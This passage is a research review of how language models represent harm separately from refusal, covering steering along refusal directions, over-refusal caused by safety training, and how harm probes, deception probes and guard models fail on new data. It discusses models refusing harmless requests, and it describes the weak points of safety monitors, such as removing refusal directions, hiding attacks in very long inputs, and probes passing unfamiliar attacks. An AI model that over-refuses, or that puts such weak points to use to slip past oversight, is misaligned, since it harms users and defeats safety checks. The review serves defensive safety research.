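The result is a *direction*, a pattern across all the activations. Researchers score a new prompt by how far its activations lie along this direction. They can also *steer* the model by adding the direction to its activations while it processes a prompt or generates text.

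Earlier research had found a single direction that controls refusal. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests, and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. Many researchers assumed that this direction represented harmfulness. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, tested the assumption by measuring activations at the last word of the user's instruction and again a few tokens later, after the fixed markers that chat software adds to signal the start of the reply. They had noticed that models refuse far fewer harmful instructions without these markers, which suggested that refusal forms at the markers.

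One study sorted instructions by whether they were harmful and whether the model refused them. At the end of the instruction, activations grouped by harm, and harmful requests that the model answered looked like other harmful requests. At the end of the markers that follow the instruction, activations grouped by the model's behaviour, and those same requests looked like harmless ones that the model answered. This gives one direction for harm and another for refusal.

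Steering along either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse, so you can't distinguish the two by counting refusals. Zhao and colleagues designed a *reply-inversion task* in which the two directions should have different effects. They gave the model a harmless instruction and asked whether it could cause harm, with "Certainly" and "No" as the possible answers. The model normally answers "No". Steering along the harm direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

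The first result is stronger, because a direction that only promoted refusal words would not make a model say "Certainly". The second is harder to interpret, because "No" is itself a refusal word. The refusal direction might leave the model's judgement of harm unchanged, as Zhao and colleagues conclude, or it might make "No" more likely regardless of that judgement.

Other findings also separate refusal from a model's internal judgement of harm. Fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions had little effect on that judgement, and some jailbreaks weakened the refusal signal while leaving the judgement largely intact. Models also refused some instructions that they internally represented as harmless. Whether a model refuses is therefore poor evidence of whether it has a harm concept.

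### Recognising harm without refusing

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three models on the same kinds of harmful and harmless prompts in 23 languages. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful prompts in ten widely used languages but only 43.9% in six languages with little text on the internet, including Swahili, Khmer and Yoruba. They refused 9.8% of harmless prompts in those six, so they still distinguished the two to some extent.

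Such a model might fail to detect the harm, or it might detect it and answer anyway. To find out which, Aziz and colleagues computed a harm direction from the ten widely used languages and scored prompts in the other languages along it. The direction still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, with an AUROC above 0.85 for most languages, including some in which the model refused fewer than a quarter of the harmful prompts. But the scores had shifted downwards.

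A shift like this can disable refusal even when harmful prompts still rank above harmless ones. Suppose a model refuses any prompt scoring above 5, and harmful prompts score 8 in English and 4 in Yoruba, while harmless ones score 1 and −1. The score separates the two classes perfectly in both languages, yet the model refuses none of the harmful Yoruba prompts. This is detector A with a weakened signal, so the model answers by default. Aziz and colleagues found that adding more of the harm direction restored many of the refusals, though some prompts still got an answer, and that rarer languages needed a larger addition.

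Their title slightly overstates this finding. They measured activations at the final token, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations group by the model's behaviour. In the widely used languages, the models also refused nearly all the harmful prompts. The direction may therefore mix harm with refusal, and the shrinkage in Yoruba could reflect weaker recognition of harm, a weaker tendency to refuse, or both.

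Park, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Fine-grained Harm Signals in LLM Safety*, separated harm from refusal more carefully. They built pairs of prompts with nearly the same wording, such as a plan for secretly growing cannabis indoors and one for secretly growing tomatoes. From these they computed a direction v_c for each of 11 categories of harm and a general direction g for all the categories together. They then removed whatever each category shared with the general direction:

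r_c = v_c − (v_c · ĝ) ĝ

Here ĝ is g scaled to a length of 1, and r_c is what remains of the category's own signal.

In Qwen2.5 7B, the category that most affected judgements of harm was not the one that most affected refusal. Adding the remaining signal for hate and harassment to harmless instructions raised the share of "Certainly" answers in the reply-inversion task by 60.6 percentage points, but it made the model refuse only 1.0% of those instructions. Adding the signal for illegal activity raised "Certainly" answers by 5.1 points and made the model refuse 7.1%.

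Ranking the categories by their effect on judgements of harm gave almost the same order in all three models, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.97. Ranking them by their effect on refusal gave less consistent orders, with correlations between 0.59 and 0.80. This pattern would be expected if models learn about harms from similar pretraining text and then go through different safety training. Park and colleagues interpret the effect on harm judgements as harm that goes beyond the category's subject matter. A simpler reading is that the signal adds hateful content to the model's representation of the instruction, in which case "Certainly" is simply the correct answer.

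### Harm directions during training

If the account of Haiku is right, directions for separate harms should appear in pretraining, and fine-tuning should make them better at triggering refusals. Olmo 3 7B, an open model, allows a rough check because intermediate versions (*checkpoints*) from throughout its training are available. Researchers computed directions for seven kinds of harm at 39 checkpoints, using 1,000 harmful prompts for each kind and ordinary instructions from Alpaca as the harmless prompts.

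In the first measurements, the directions separated harmful from harmless test prompts with an AUROC of about 0.9 even when training had barely begun and the network was close to random. A network in that state has no concept of harm. The separation was possible because the two sets of prompts used different words, and even a random network's activations differ from word to word. After a language model rewrote the test prompts in other vocabulary, the AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8, then rose during training.

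A closer comparison paired harmful prompts with copies in which the harmful content was replaced by something benign. The untrained network scored near chance, and the AUROC mostly rose during training. When the benign copies were also given a different sentence structure, some of the suspiciously high early scores returned. Similar caution applies to the results for low-resource languages, because Aziz and colleagues' harmful and harmless prompts were not matched pairs, and differences in subject matter can remain after translation.

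The seven directions never merged into one. The directions for violence, drugs and weapons, financial crime and other non-violent crime stayed close together, while the one for privacy violation stayed furthest away. This arrangement changed mainly early in pretraining, but part of it was already visible in the random network, so that part must reflect vocabulary.

The researchers also steered the finished chatbot with directions computed at different stages of training. Directions from the earliest checkpoints produced gibberish or unpredictable effects. Those from about step 100,000 of pretraining onward modestly raised or lowered the refusal rate as expected, and those computed after fine-tuning were much more effective. This fits the idea that fine-tuning connects existing knowledge of harms to refusal. Steering towards harm could make the chatbot refuse nearly everything, but steering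 away from harm only slightly reduced refusals from their normal rate of 32% on a set of prompts of which half were harmful, so something besides these directions must also have been causing refusals.

### Refusing harmless requests

Safety training tends to make models refuse harmless requests as well, which researchers call *over-refusal*. For example, a model may refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a Python process. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models on 20,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca and 1,000 harmful requests paired with refusals. The two larger models then gave safe responses to more than 90% of harmful test prompts, but the models also refused more than 20% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful. Refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts rose together during training.

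Lu and colleagues explain this through the way training on one prompt affects another. If a training step makes the model more likely to refuse prompt x, the change in its probability of refusing another prompt x′ is roughly proportional to the size of

K(x′, x) = ∇z(x′) ∇z(x)ᵀ

where z(x) is the list of logits for the first word of the reply, and ∇z(x) describes how those logits would change with each of the model's weights. K is large when the two prompts depend on the same weights in similar ways. For harmful prompts and harmless ones that sounded harmful, it was high at the start of fine-tuning and stayed high. Training the model to refuse the first group therefore trained it to refuse much of the second.

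The effect partly extended to ordinary prompts. In the smallest model, for example, the probability of refusing to describe how a hurricane forms rose to about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) looked for the cues that trigger refusals. Harmful training examples also contain harmless material. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents also mentions an office, a cabinet and retrieving documents, and training pairs all of it with a refusal. Xue and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each harmful example to keep only the harmless material, and called the results *refusal triggers*.

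Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 8B without safeguards refused 3.6% of these harmless rewrites. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. When training also included ordinary examples, which carried most of the weight, it still refused 71%, but only 45% of looser rewrites that dropped some of the original events and objects. Refusal therefore increased with resemblance to the training examples, as it would with detector A.

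Xue and colleagues then replaced the ordinary training examples, about 22,000 instructions from Alpaca, with 248 of the harmless rewrites. The table shows the results for the same Llama model.

| Test | Before safety training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with harmless rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks refused (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
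| General questions refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Hard harmless prompts refused (OR-Bench) | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

The model trained with Alpaca refused nearly every school maths problem. A residual default explains this better than refusal triggers do, because maths problems have little in common with harmful requests. Alpaca instructions have a recognisable style, so the model could have learned to answer anything in that style and refuse the rest, as detector B would. The rewrites rule out this shortcut because they resemble the harmful examples in everything except the harm. To tell the two apart, the model has to learn something closer to harm itself, and answering can become the default.

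As with the digit network, the result depended on how closely the rewrites matched the originals. When Xue and colleagues trained on looser rewrites, refusals of general questions rose from 21% to between 55% and 60%. The overall mix of examples probably doesn't explain the rise, since the set with far more harmless examples produced far more refusals, although the weights in the training loss could have offset the difference in numbers.

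Even with the same data, the training method can apparently affect which class becomes the residual default. When trained with reinforcement learning instead of ordinary fine-tuning, the model that used Alpaca refused no maths problems and only 2.1% of database tasks. But it still refused 98.5% of the hard OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless but sound harmful. That pattern looks like a default of answering combined with a harm feature that responds to surface cues.

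The harmless rewrites did not fully solve the problem either. Xue and colleagues write that their method brought refusals below the original level, but every refusal rate in their table is higher than before safety training. They also counted refusals by searching for set phrases, which can misclassify some replies.

Before ordinary safety training, Lu and colleagues added a stage meant to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones that sound harmful. Using 500 of the first kind and 250 of the second, they adjusted the layers up to the middle of the network so that the activations for the two groups moved apart. On OR-Bench, the share of harmless prompts that got an answer rose from 34% to 71% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 59% to 85% for Llama 3 8B. Safety scores fell by only one or two points, but a judge model chose the earlier versions' answers to ordinary questions slightly more often.

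When they instead added the 250 harmless prompts to ordinary safety training, the figures were only 53% and 59%. This seems to conflict with Xue and colleagues' success with 248 examples, but either of two differences could explain the result. Lu and colleagues kept all 20,000 Alpaca instructions in the mix, so a model could still get most of its harmless examples right by recognising their style. Their added prompts were also not rewrites of the harmful ones in the training set. Neither group tested the other's setup.

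### Harms that are rare in the training data

Over-refusal concerns harmless inputs, but the test also includes novel harmful ones. For these, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (Kumar, Smith and Yadav, 2026) compared how models handled categories of harm that were common in their safety training with how they handled rare ones.

They used *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a standard training method. Each example consists of a prompt x, a safe response y⁺ and an unsafe response y⁻, and the loss is

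−ln σ( β [ ln(π(y⁺|x) / π_ref(y⁺|x)) − ln(π(y⁻|x) / π_ref(y⁻|x)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model assigns to a response, π_ref is the probability that a reference copy of the starting model assigns to it, σ converts its input to a number between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference copy. The loss falls as the safe response becomes more likely relative to the unsafe one.

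Kumar and colleagues took 92,840 such pairs from two public collections and kept only 10,931. In one collection, 82% of the responses labelled as preferred were unsafe, because annotators only had to pick the less harmful of two. They trained three models with 8 to 9 billion parameters, whose safeguards other developers had already removed, and tested them on harmful requests from SORRY-Bench, AdvBench and HEx-PHI. GPT-4o-mini assigned a category to every prompt and judged the responses.

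Categories that each made up less than 5% of the training prompts accounted for 39% of the test prompts. After standard DPO training, the models gave harmful responses to 29.7% of the requests in these rare categories and to 16.5% of the others. This gap suggests that refusal depends partly on whether the training data covered a harm, as it would with detector A. But the models still avoided harmful responses to about 70% of the requests in rare categories, so much of the training carried over.

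The second method, *staged training*, uses the same pairs in a different order. It first measures how hard each pair is for the untrained model:

m = cos(ŷ, y⁺) − cos(ŷ, y⁻)

The model generates its own response ŷ, and the formula compares the embedding of ŷ with those of the safe and unsafe responses. A high m means the model already leans towards the safe response, so the pair is easy. Kumar and colleagues divided the pairs into easy, medium and hard groups and trained on each in turn, replacing the reference copy with the latest model after each stage. Each stage began with its easiest pairs, and harder ones were added gradually. Half of the stage's pairs were available a quarter of the way through it, and about 71% at the midpoint.

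Staged training reduced harmful responses to 7.5% in the rare categories and 4.4% in the others. The table shows both methods, averaged over the three models.

| Category of request | Share of training prompts | Harmful responses, standard DPO | Harmful responses, staged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate, harassment and violence | 27.4% | 7.1% | 1.4% |
| Illegal activity | 26.1% | 21.6% | 2.6% |
| Physical harm | 12.2% | 8.3% | 1.9% |
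| Other or not clearly harmful | 10.6% | 51.8% | 32.1% |
| Privacy violation | 10.0% | 9.8% | 5.3% |
| Economic harm | 3.4% | 32.6% | 8.2% |
| Fraud and deception | 2.5% | 36.2% | 4.5% |
| Malware and cyberattacks | 2.1% | 24.2% | 3.8% |
| Adult sexual content | 2.1% | 19.3% | 9.3% |
| Political campaigning | 1.7% | 43.5% | 15.0% |
| Unqualified professional advice | 1.3% | 42.3% | 18.7% |
| Child sexual abuse | 0.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

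Kumar and colleagues stress that the gain was largest where coverage was thinnest. That is true in percentage points, but staged training removed about three quarters of the harmful responses in both the rare categories and the others. Harmful responses were 1.8 times as likely in the rare categories as in the others before staged training, and 1.7 times as likely afterward. Staged training therefore improved refusal generally, with little additional benefit for rare harms.

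Even so, a model that can learn to refuse 92% of rare harms from these pairs must have been able to relate them to something broader than the categories they covered. Standard training on the same pairs failed to bring this out. Some of the gain may come from stronger training, since a new reference copy at each stage lets the model move further from where it began. But an earlier staged method also replaced the reference copy, with the examples in random order within each stage. It lowered the average harmful response rate on the three benchmarks from 23.5% to only about 19%, compared with 9.9% for Kumar and colleagues' method.

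After staged training, the models refused at most 1.1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, so they did not achieve this by refusing everything. This is encouraging evidence of something closer to detector C, although XSTest is a single small benchmark. The reinforcement-learning model in the previous experiment refused no maths problems but almost all of the hard OR-Bench prompts, so a low refusal rate on one harmless test is weak evidence of a low rate on another.

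### Coverage or difficulty

The rare categories may also have been harder for reasons unrelated to their rarity. Child sexual abuse made up 0.9% of the training prompts, the smallest share, and no model gave a harmful response to it. Illegal activity made up 26.1%, and the models gave harmful responses to 21.6% of those requests. Hate made up nearly the same share, but its harmful response rate was a third as high.

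For the 11 named harms, the rank correlation between training share and harmful responses under standard DPO is weak, at about −0.3. It is about −0.8 when child sexual abuse is excluded. Because one category changes the result this much, these data are not enough to determine how important coverage is.

The categories with the highest rates have something else in common. Requests for political or professional advice are usually legitimate, and a harmful one may differ from a harmless one only in a detail. The most extreme case is the group that GPT-4o-mini found not clearly harmful, where standard DPO left a rate of 51.8% despite a tenth of the training prompts. (Because this group counts as well covered, it narrows the reported gap. Without it, the rate for the common categories would be 13.8% instead of 16.5%.)

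Park and colleagues' measurements on other models, using a similar list of categories, are consistent with this. Malware, economic harm, fraud, political campaigning and financial advice had little or no signal of their own that could make a harmless instruction seem harmful. Their closest counterparts in Kumar and colleagues' list are the five named harms with the highest rates under standard DPO. Child abuse and adult content, the two rare categories that the models handled best, did have such a signal. The match is suggestive, but nobody predicted it, and the five categories with weak signals were also all rare in the training data.

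Models that read images as well as text also refuse some kinds of harm more strongly than others. In *DUAL-Bench* (2025), child sexual exploitation and self-harm drew the strongest refusals from nearly every family of models tested. This agreement across developers suggests that some harms are easier to recognise, but it could also mean that every developer trains hardest on the same few harms.

Kumar and colleagues' models had also received safety training before other developers removed their safeguards, and some of its effects may have remained. A model could then refuse requests about child sexual abuse because of that earlier training rather than the 10,931 pairs. The harmful response rate for each category before DPO would help to show whether this happened, but Kumar and colleagues report only averages for whole benchmarks, which ranged from 73% to 94%. A cleaner test would be to train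 copies of one model on different amounts of data from a single category and keep everything else the same.

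## Probes that read harm from a model's activations

A model's activations can encode that a request is harmful even when the model answers it, so a probe trained on them could catch harmful requests that the model fails to refuse. But a probe can also learn differences between the labelled prompts that have nothing to do with harm. Two studies reached nearly opposite conclusions. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, found that probes rely on surface patterns and fail on new data. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, found a direction that separates harmful from harmless prompts in 12 models, using only 100 examples of each.

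### New attacks that pass as safe

Wang and colleagues trained support vector machines on the activations of seven models with 4 to 72 billion parameters, taken from the last layer at the prompt's last token. The harmless examples came from Alpaca and the harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The classifiers were at least 98.8% accurate on held-out prompts from the same collections. The table shows the results on three new collections, averaged over the seven models, with the range in brackets.

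| Harmful training set | HarmBench attacks caught | AdvBench attacks caught | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 21% (11–31%) | 29% (12–43%) | 16% (12–21%) |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 3% (0–8%) | 6% (0–15%) | 7% (5–11%) |

The probes labelled most new prompts "safe", whether or not they were harmful, as detector A would. Detector B would have flagged most of the Dolly prompts as harmful. The mix of labels probably didn't cause the probes to favour "safe", because the researchers capped each collection at 500 prompts to keep the classes more balanced.

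With ForbiddenQuestions as the harmful training set, the probes for six of the seven models flagged a larger share of harmless Dolly prompts than of HarmBench attacks. This doesn't fit detector A, which treats all novel inputs alike.

### Questions against commands

The paired training datasets suggest that a probe could separate them by learning to treat questions as harmful and instructions as safe. ForbiddenQuestions, as its name indicates, consists of questions, and *Safety Beyond the Interface* (Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi, 2026) describes BeaverTails as question-answer pairs. Alpaca consists mainly of instructions. Such a probe would classify AdvBench prompts as safe, because they are direct instructions. It would also flag the questions in Dolly, such as the one about hardwood and softwood that *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) gives as an example.

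If so, the probes have no general default, and "safe" is the label they learned for commands. This interpretation is based on descriptions of the collections, not on a count of the questions and commands in them. Training probes with harmless questions would test it. Wang and colleagues had SimpleQA and NaturalQuestions, which would both be suitable, but the probes they tested on new data were trained with only Alpaca as harmless examples.

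The comparison of layers also suggests that the probes may rely on a simple cue. Probes on the first layer, where a model has barely begun to combine words, reached 94% to 98% accuracy on familiar data. On AdvBench they caught 23% to 33%, compared with 32% to 46% in the middle layer and 34% to 43% in the last, so choosing a different layer would not have fixed the problem.

### Harmless prompts with a harmful shape

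Wang and colleagues ran several controls to find out what the probes had learned. They began with naive Bayes classifiers, which only count words and short phrases. These were 84% to 100% accurate on familiar data, mostly above 95%. Vocabulary alone is therefore nearly enough to separate the collections, although this does not prove that the probes use it.

In the next control, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each prompt with something benign but kept the sentence pattern, so "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original harmful prompts wrongly labeled 63% to 92% of these rewrites as harmful.

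These rewrites are near-copies of the training data, so a default for unfamiliar inputs would have little effect on the result. The result is consistent with a detector whose "harm" feature responds to sentence form. However, some of the rewrites may have been poor. The researchers asked GPT-4o for replacements that resembled the originals in sound or form, and their example turns "launder money" into "lauder clothes", which a model could read as a misspelt request about money laundering.

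When GPT-4o then reworded the harmless rewrites using different sentence patterns, false alarms fell to between 0% and 17%, so sentence form had a large effect. But the researchers didn't reword the harmful originals, so the results don't show whether the probes would still catch reworded harmful prompts, as detector C would, or miss them.

The probes also responded to alarming words. They flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which use words such as "kill" in innocent ways. Many of these prompts are questions, so a probe that associates questions with harm would flag them for that reason too.

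The models themselves may still be able to recognise harm despite these results. When asked directly whether a prompt was harmful, three of them answered correctly for 96.5% to 99.8% of HarmBench and AdvBench prompts and for nearly all Alpaca and Dolly prompts. This comparison left out the harmless rewrites and XSTest, so it doesn't show whether the models' answers also depend on alarming words.

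### A direction from 200 prompts

Llorente-Saguer used four families of small models, most with 0.5 to 1.3 billion parameters. Each family included a base model, an instruction-tuned version, and an *abliterated* version, from which other developers had removed the refusal direction. For each prompt, the probe takes the highest value that each activation reaches at any token. Training then looks for a direction w, of length 1, that maximises

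U(w) = (1/n₊n₋) Σ_i Σ_j σ(w·(x_i − x_j))

Here x_i is a harmful prompt, x_j is a harmless one, n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of each, and σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. This is a smooth version of AUROC, so training rewards ranking harmful prompts above harmless ones and does not set a threshold.

The probes reached a mean AUROC of 0.982 with 100 prompts from AdvBench and 100 from Alpaca, plus 50 from each for choosing the layer. Their recall was 0.797 at a false positive rate of 1%. The table shows the AUROC for each combination of sources.

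| Harmful prompts | Against Alpaca | Against harmless XSTest prompts |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.992 | 0.998 |
| HarmBench | 0.961 | 0.979 |
| JailbreakBench | 0.962 | 0.975 |

The AUROC for the abliterated models was within 0.003 of the AUROC for their instruction-tuned counterparts. The signal therefore does not depend on a working refusal mechanism, which is consistent with the finding that models represent harm and refusal separately.

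Only two of the three harmful benchmarks described as held out in the paper's abstract test transfer to new sources, because the third, AdvBench, also supplied the training examples. AdvBench accounts for 370 of the 670 harmful test prompts. If the probes caught all 370 at the 1% threshold, an overall recall of 0.797 would mean they caught only about 55% of the prompts from the two new sources.

XSTest was meant to be the harder control, but the AUROC against it was higher in every row. The probes scored innocent prompts about killing and shooting as less harmful than ordinary instructions, which is evidence against the idea that they simply respond to alarming words. But AdvBench consists of commands and many XSTest prompts are questions, so a direction that partly tracked the style of AdvBench's commands would give the same result. This would be the reverse of the problem suspected in the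 other study's probes.

Llorente-Saguer removed one shortcut by stripping the final punctuation from every prompt. Before this, a classifier that checked only for that punctuation separated AdvBench from Alpaca with an AUROC above 0.99. Wang and colleagues read the activations at the last token, where such punctuation would be. If they left it in, their probes may have learned little more than punctuation from some of the pairs.

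More than one direction in the activations can also be used to detect harm. Reading the last token of a prompt in chat format gave a direction about 73° away from the one found by reading the highest values across all tokens. Both directions detected harm well, and removing the last-token direction from the activations hardly affected detection based on the highest values. Llorente-Saguer concludes that a probe finds a direction that works for one way of reading the activations, and that this need not be the feature the model uses to recognise harm.

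### What a high AUROC can hide

A service that handles a million harmless messages a day would wrongly flag 10,000 of them at a false positive rate of 1%. Recall at that rate or below therefore matters more to an operator than AUROC. Llorente-Saguer tested ShieldGemma, a guard model with 9 billion parameters, on the same prompts and found an AUROC of 0.939, but the model caught only 30.4% of the harmful prompts at a 1% false positive rate.

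A simple example gives almost the same figures. Suppose that 91% of harmless prompts score below every harmful one. The other 9% sound alarming, and each of them outscores 70% of the harmful prompts. The AUROC is then

0.91 × 1 + 0.09 × 0.30 = 0.937

To flag only 1% of harmless prompts, the threshold has to be above the scores of most harmless prompts that sound alarming, and only 30% of the harmful prompts score that high. ShieldGemma's results fit this pattern. At a 1% false positive rate, it caught 80% to 95% of each harmful set when the harmless prompts came only from Alpaca, but 15% to 31% when they came only from XSTest.

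David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, found similar gaps when they tested probes on datasets held out of training. On AdvBench, the AUROC was 0.983 with Llama 3.1 8B and 0.980 with Gemma 4 12B, but recall at a 1% false positive rate was 77.7% for Llama and 21.0% for Gemma.

A change that improves the AUROC can make recall worse. After the user's message, the researchers added a short instruction asking the model to begin its reply by classifying the input. They read the activations at the end of that instruction. The table shows how this affected the Llama probe on HarmBench.

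| Added instruction | AUROC | Recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.809 | 24.2% |
| Classify as A or B | 0.900 | 4.5% |
| Classify as malicious or benign | 0.911 | 44.8% |

Asking for meaningless labels improved the probe's overall ranking almost as much as asking about malice, but the probe was still nearly useless at a strict threshold. Averaged over nine attack datasets, naming the real classes raised recall by about 20 percentage points for Llama and 24 for Gemma, but by less than 5 for Qwen 3.5. The harmless prompts came from ordinary chats and instructions, so these figures don't show how the change affects harmless questions that sound dangerous.

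### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies differ in almost every choice that could affect the result.

| | Wang and colleagues | Llorente-Saguer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful training prompts | BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions | AdvBench |
| Harmless training prompts | Alpaca | Alpaca, without final punctuation |
| Models | 4 to 72 billion parameters | Mostly 0.5 to 1.3 billion, up to 9 billion |
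| Activations | Last token, last layer | Highest values across tokens, layer chosen on extra examples |
| Fitting method | Support vector machine | Direct optimisation of ranking |
| Main measure on new data | Accuracy at the trained threshold | AUROC, and recall at a threshold set on the test prompts |

Where the probe reads the activations is probably not the main cause. The earlier study got similarly poor results at three layers, and the later one got good results from the last token. Logistic regression and a small neural network also flagged most of the harmless rewrites, so replacing the support vector machine would probably not have helped much.

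Fomin comes close to directly testing the effect of the training data. Like the probes Wang and colleagues trained, his main probe is linear, and it reads nearly the same activations of Llama 3.1 8B, at the last token of the user's message in the final layer. But he trained it on a large mixture of datasets, leaving out one at a time for testing. It caught 90.8% of AdvBench, compared with 15% and 42% for their two probes for that model. On HarmBench it caught 42.8%, compared with 8% and 29%. The mixture still contained harmful commands when AdvBench was left out, so the probe could not treat every command as safe.

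The choice of measure matters too. A downward shift in scores, like the one Aziz and colleagues found in rarer languages, lowers recall at a fixed threshold but not the AUROC. Such a shift can't fully explain the earlier study's results, though, because several of the ForbiddenQuestions probes flagged a smaller share of harmful prompts than of harmless ones at the trained threshold, which is worse than flagging at random.

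### Recognising the dataset instead of the harm

Training on more data did not entirely stop probes from doing worse on unfamiliar datasets. In Fomin's tests, the Llama probe's AUROC was 0.996 when the data mixture was split at random, but 0.912 on datasets left out of training. Across four models, the gap was 8 to 17 percentage points.

Most of the datasets contained only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe could predict the label by recognising the source dataset. Another classifier identified the source from the same activations 89% of the time. Removing the 16 directions that best identified the source lowered accuracy on new datasets by 1.75 points on average, with detection rising by 21 points for one set of attacks and falling by 34 for another. The signals for source and harm evidently overlap.

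Errors on new datasets are more often missed attacks than false alarms. Across the six attack-only datasets, the Llama probe caught 73% on average, ranging from 43% on HarmBench to 99% on a set of attacks on AI agents. Across the five harmless datasets, it passed 94%. Fomin weighted the two classes equally in training, so the mix of labels doesn't explain the difference. But most of the harmless datasets were collections of chats or instructions, and leaving one out made little difference when similar ones remained. The probe flagged 17% of the Enron emails, the harmless dataset least like the others.

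In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) used a better-matched training set, XSTest. Most of its types of safe prompt have unsafe counterparts with the same alarming words, so vocabulary is a much weaker clue to harm. On prompt types left out of training, probes for four base models reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. This is good evidence that the probes detect something beyond vocabulary.

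Their advantage shrank on OR-Bench, where the probes scored between 0.669 and 0.840 and the text classifier 0.640. At the default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of toxic prompts, 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sounded harmful, and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. Since the training set consisted of alarming prompts and their counterparts, ordinary instructions were new to the probes. They passed nearly all of them, so "safe" seems to be the default here too. The harmful cues go beyond the training prompts but include the appearance of harm as well as harm itself. (OR-Bench's labels come from automatic moderation, so some of the apparent errors may be correct.)

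The thresholds transferred worse than the rankings. When Tsatsos set the threshold to catch 90% of unsafe XSTest prompts, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of toxic OR-Bench prompts. When he reused the probes on reasoning models derived from the same base models, the AUROC on OR-Bench changed by at most about 0.04, but the probes now flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

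### Short training prompts and very long inputs

Input length also changes when probes are used in production. Kramár and colleagues tested their probes for cyberattack requests on long inputs by surrounding each request with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens, while most of the probes had been trained only on short ones. The probes differed in how they combined evidence from separate tokens.

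| Probe | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weighting of tokens (attention) | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Sum of 20 separate maximum scores | 0.0% | 82.1% |
| Highest average in any ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.3% | 1.2% |

Averaging mostly explains the first result. Suppose a probe gives +10 to each token of a 100-token harmful request and −1 to every other token in a 900,000-token prompt. The average score is about −0.999, almost the same as the −1 it would be without the request.

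Taking the maximum has the opposite weakness, because false alarms become more likely as prompts get longer. If each harmless token independently has a one-in-a-million chance of a high score, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000. In this test, how scores were combined largely determined whether a probe behaved like detector A or detector B on long inputs.

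The ten-token window avoids both problems, since a short passage can raise the score but a single odd token has less effect. Training an attention probe on long prompts worked about as well but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. These results concern harm in an unfamiliar setting, so they don't show whether the probes would detect a new kind of cyberattack.

Kramár and colleagues also combined a probe with a language model that reviews an input only when the probe's score falls between two thresholds. This saves money and corrects some of the probe's uncertain verdicts. But a probe with detector A's default would score a novel attack below the lower threshold, so the language model would never review it.

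### Probes for deception

Some probes are trained to detect lies instead of harmful requests, and they raise the same question about what the training examples have in common. *Rift* (2026) used Qwen2.5 1.5B to train one on honest and false answers to 12 history questions. The probe also separated lies from honest answers about geography and science perfectly (AUROC 1.000).

But every prompt that produced a lie began with the same invitation to play a fiction game, while the honest prompts were short, direct questions. The paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned this difference instead of deception. Testing it on new subjects could not rule this out, because the template stayed the same. Testing the probe on honest answers within the fiction game and lies outside it would separate the two explanations.

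*Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier probes for truth, lies or deception on a dataset of role-played characters who contradict the facts. All eight are linear and differ mainly in their training examples, so the paper treats the comparison as more about training sets than probe designs.

Deception may also be too varied for one probe to detect. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, report that existing probes respond to spurious cues and flag honest answers even in simple cases. Their best single probe improved the AUROC by only 0.032. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception improved it by 0.108, but they made that choice after seeing the results. The instructions used to produce the honest and deceptive training examples accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance.

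They recommend that organisations decide which kinds of deception worry them and use probes matched to those kinds. Their tests on synthetic data suggest that matched probes can achieve most of the gain when the kind of deception is known in advance. A kind that nobody anticipated would have no matching probe, so the verdict would again depend on how the existing probes treat unfamiliar inputs.

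## Guard models tested on new prompts and held-out categories

Developers tell a guard model what counts as unsafe, usually with a list of categories or a written policy. If the list or policy leaves out a harm, the guard can label it "safe" and still be following its instructions. A guard's failure on a new kind of harm may therefore come from its instructions rather than from what the network has learned.

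### Lists and written policies

Llama Guard reads a conversation and a list of unsafe categories. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, names the categories violated. Inan and colleagues gave the original version six categories, including sexual content and illegal weapons. They relabelled some unsafe examples as "safe" to train the model to consider only the categories on the list it receives. A request for an illegal gun therefore counts as unsafe only if the list includes weapons.

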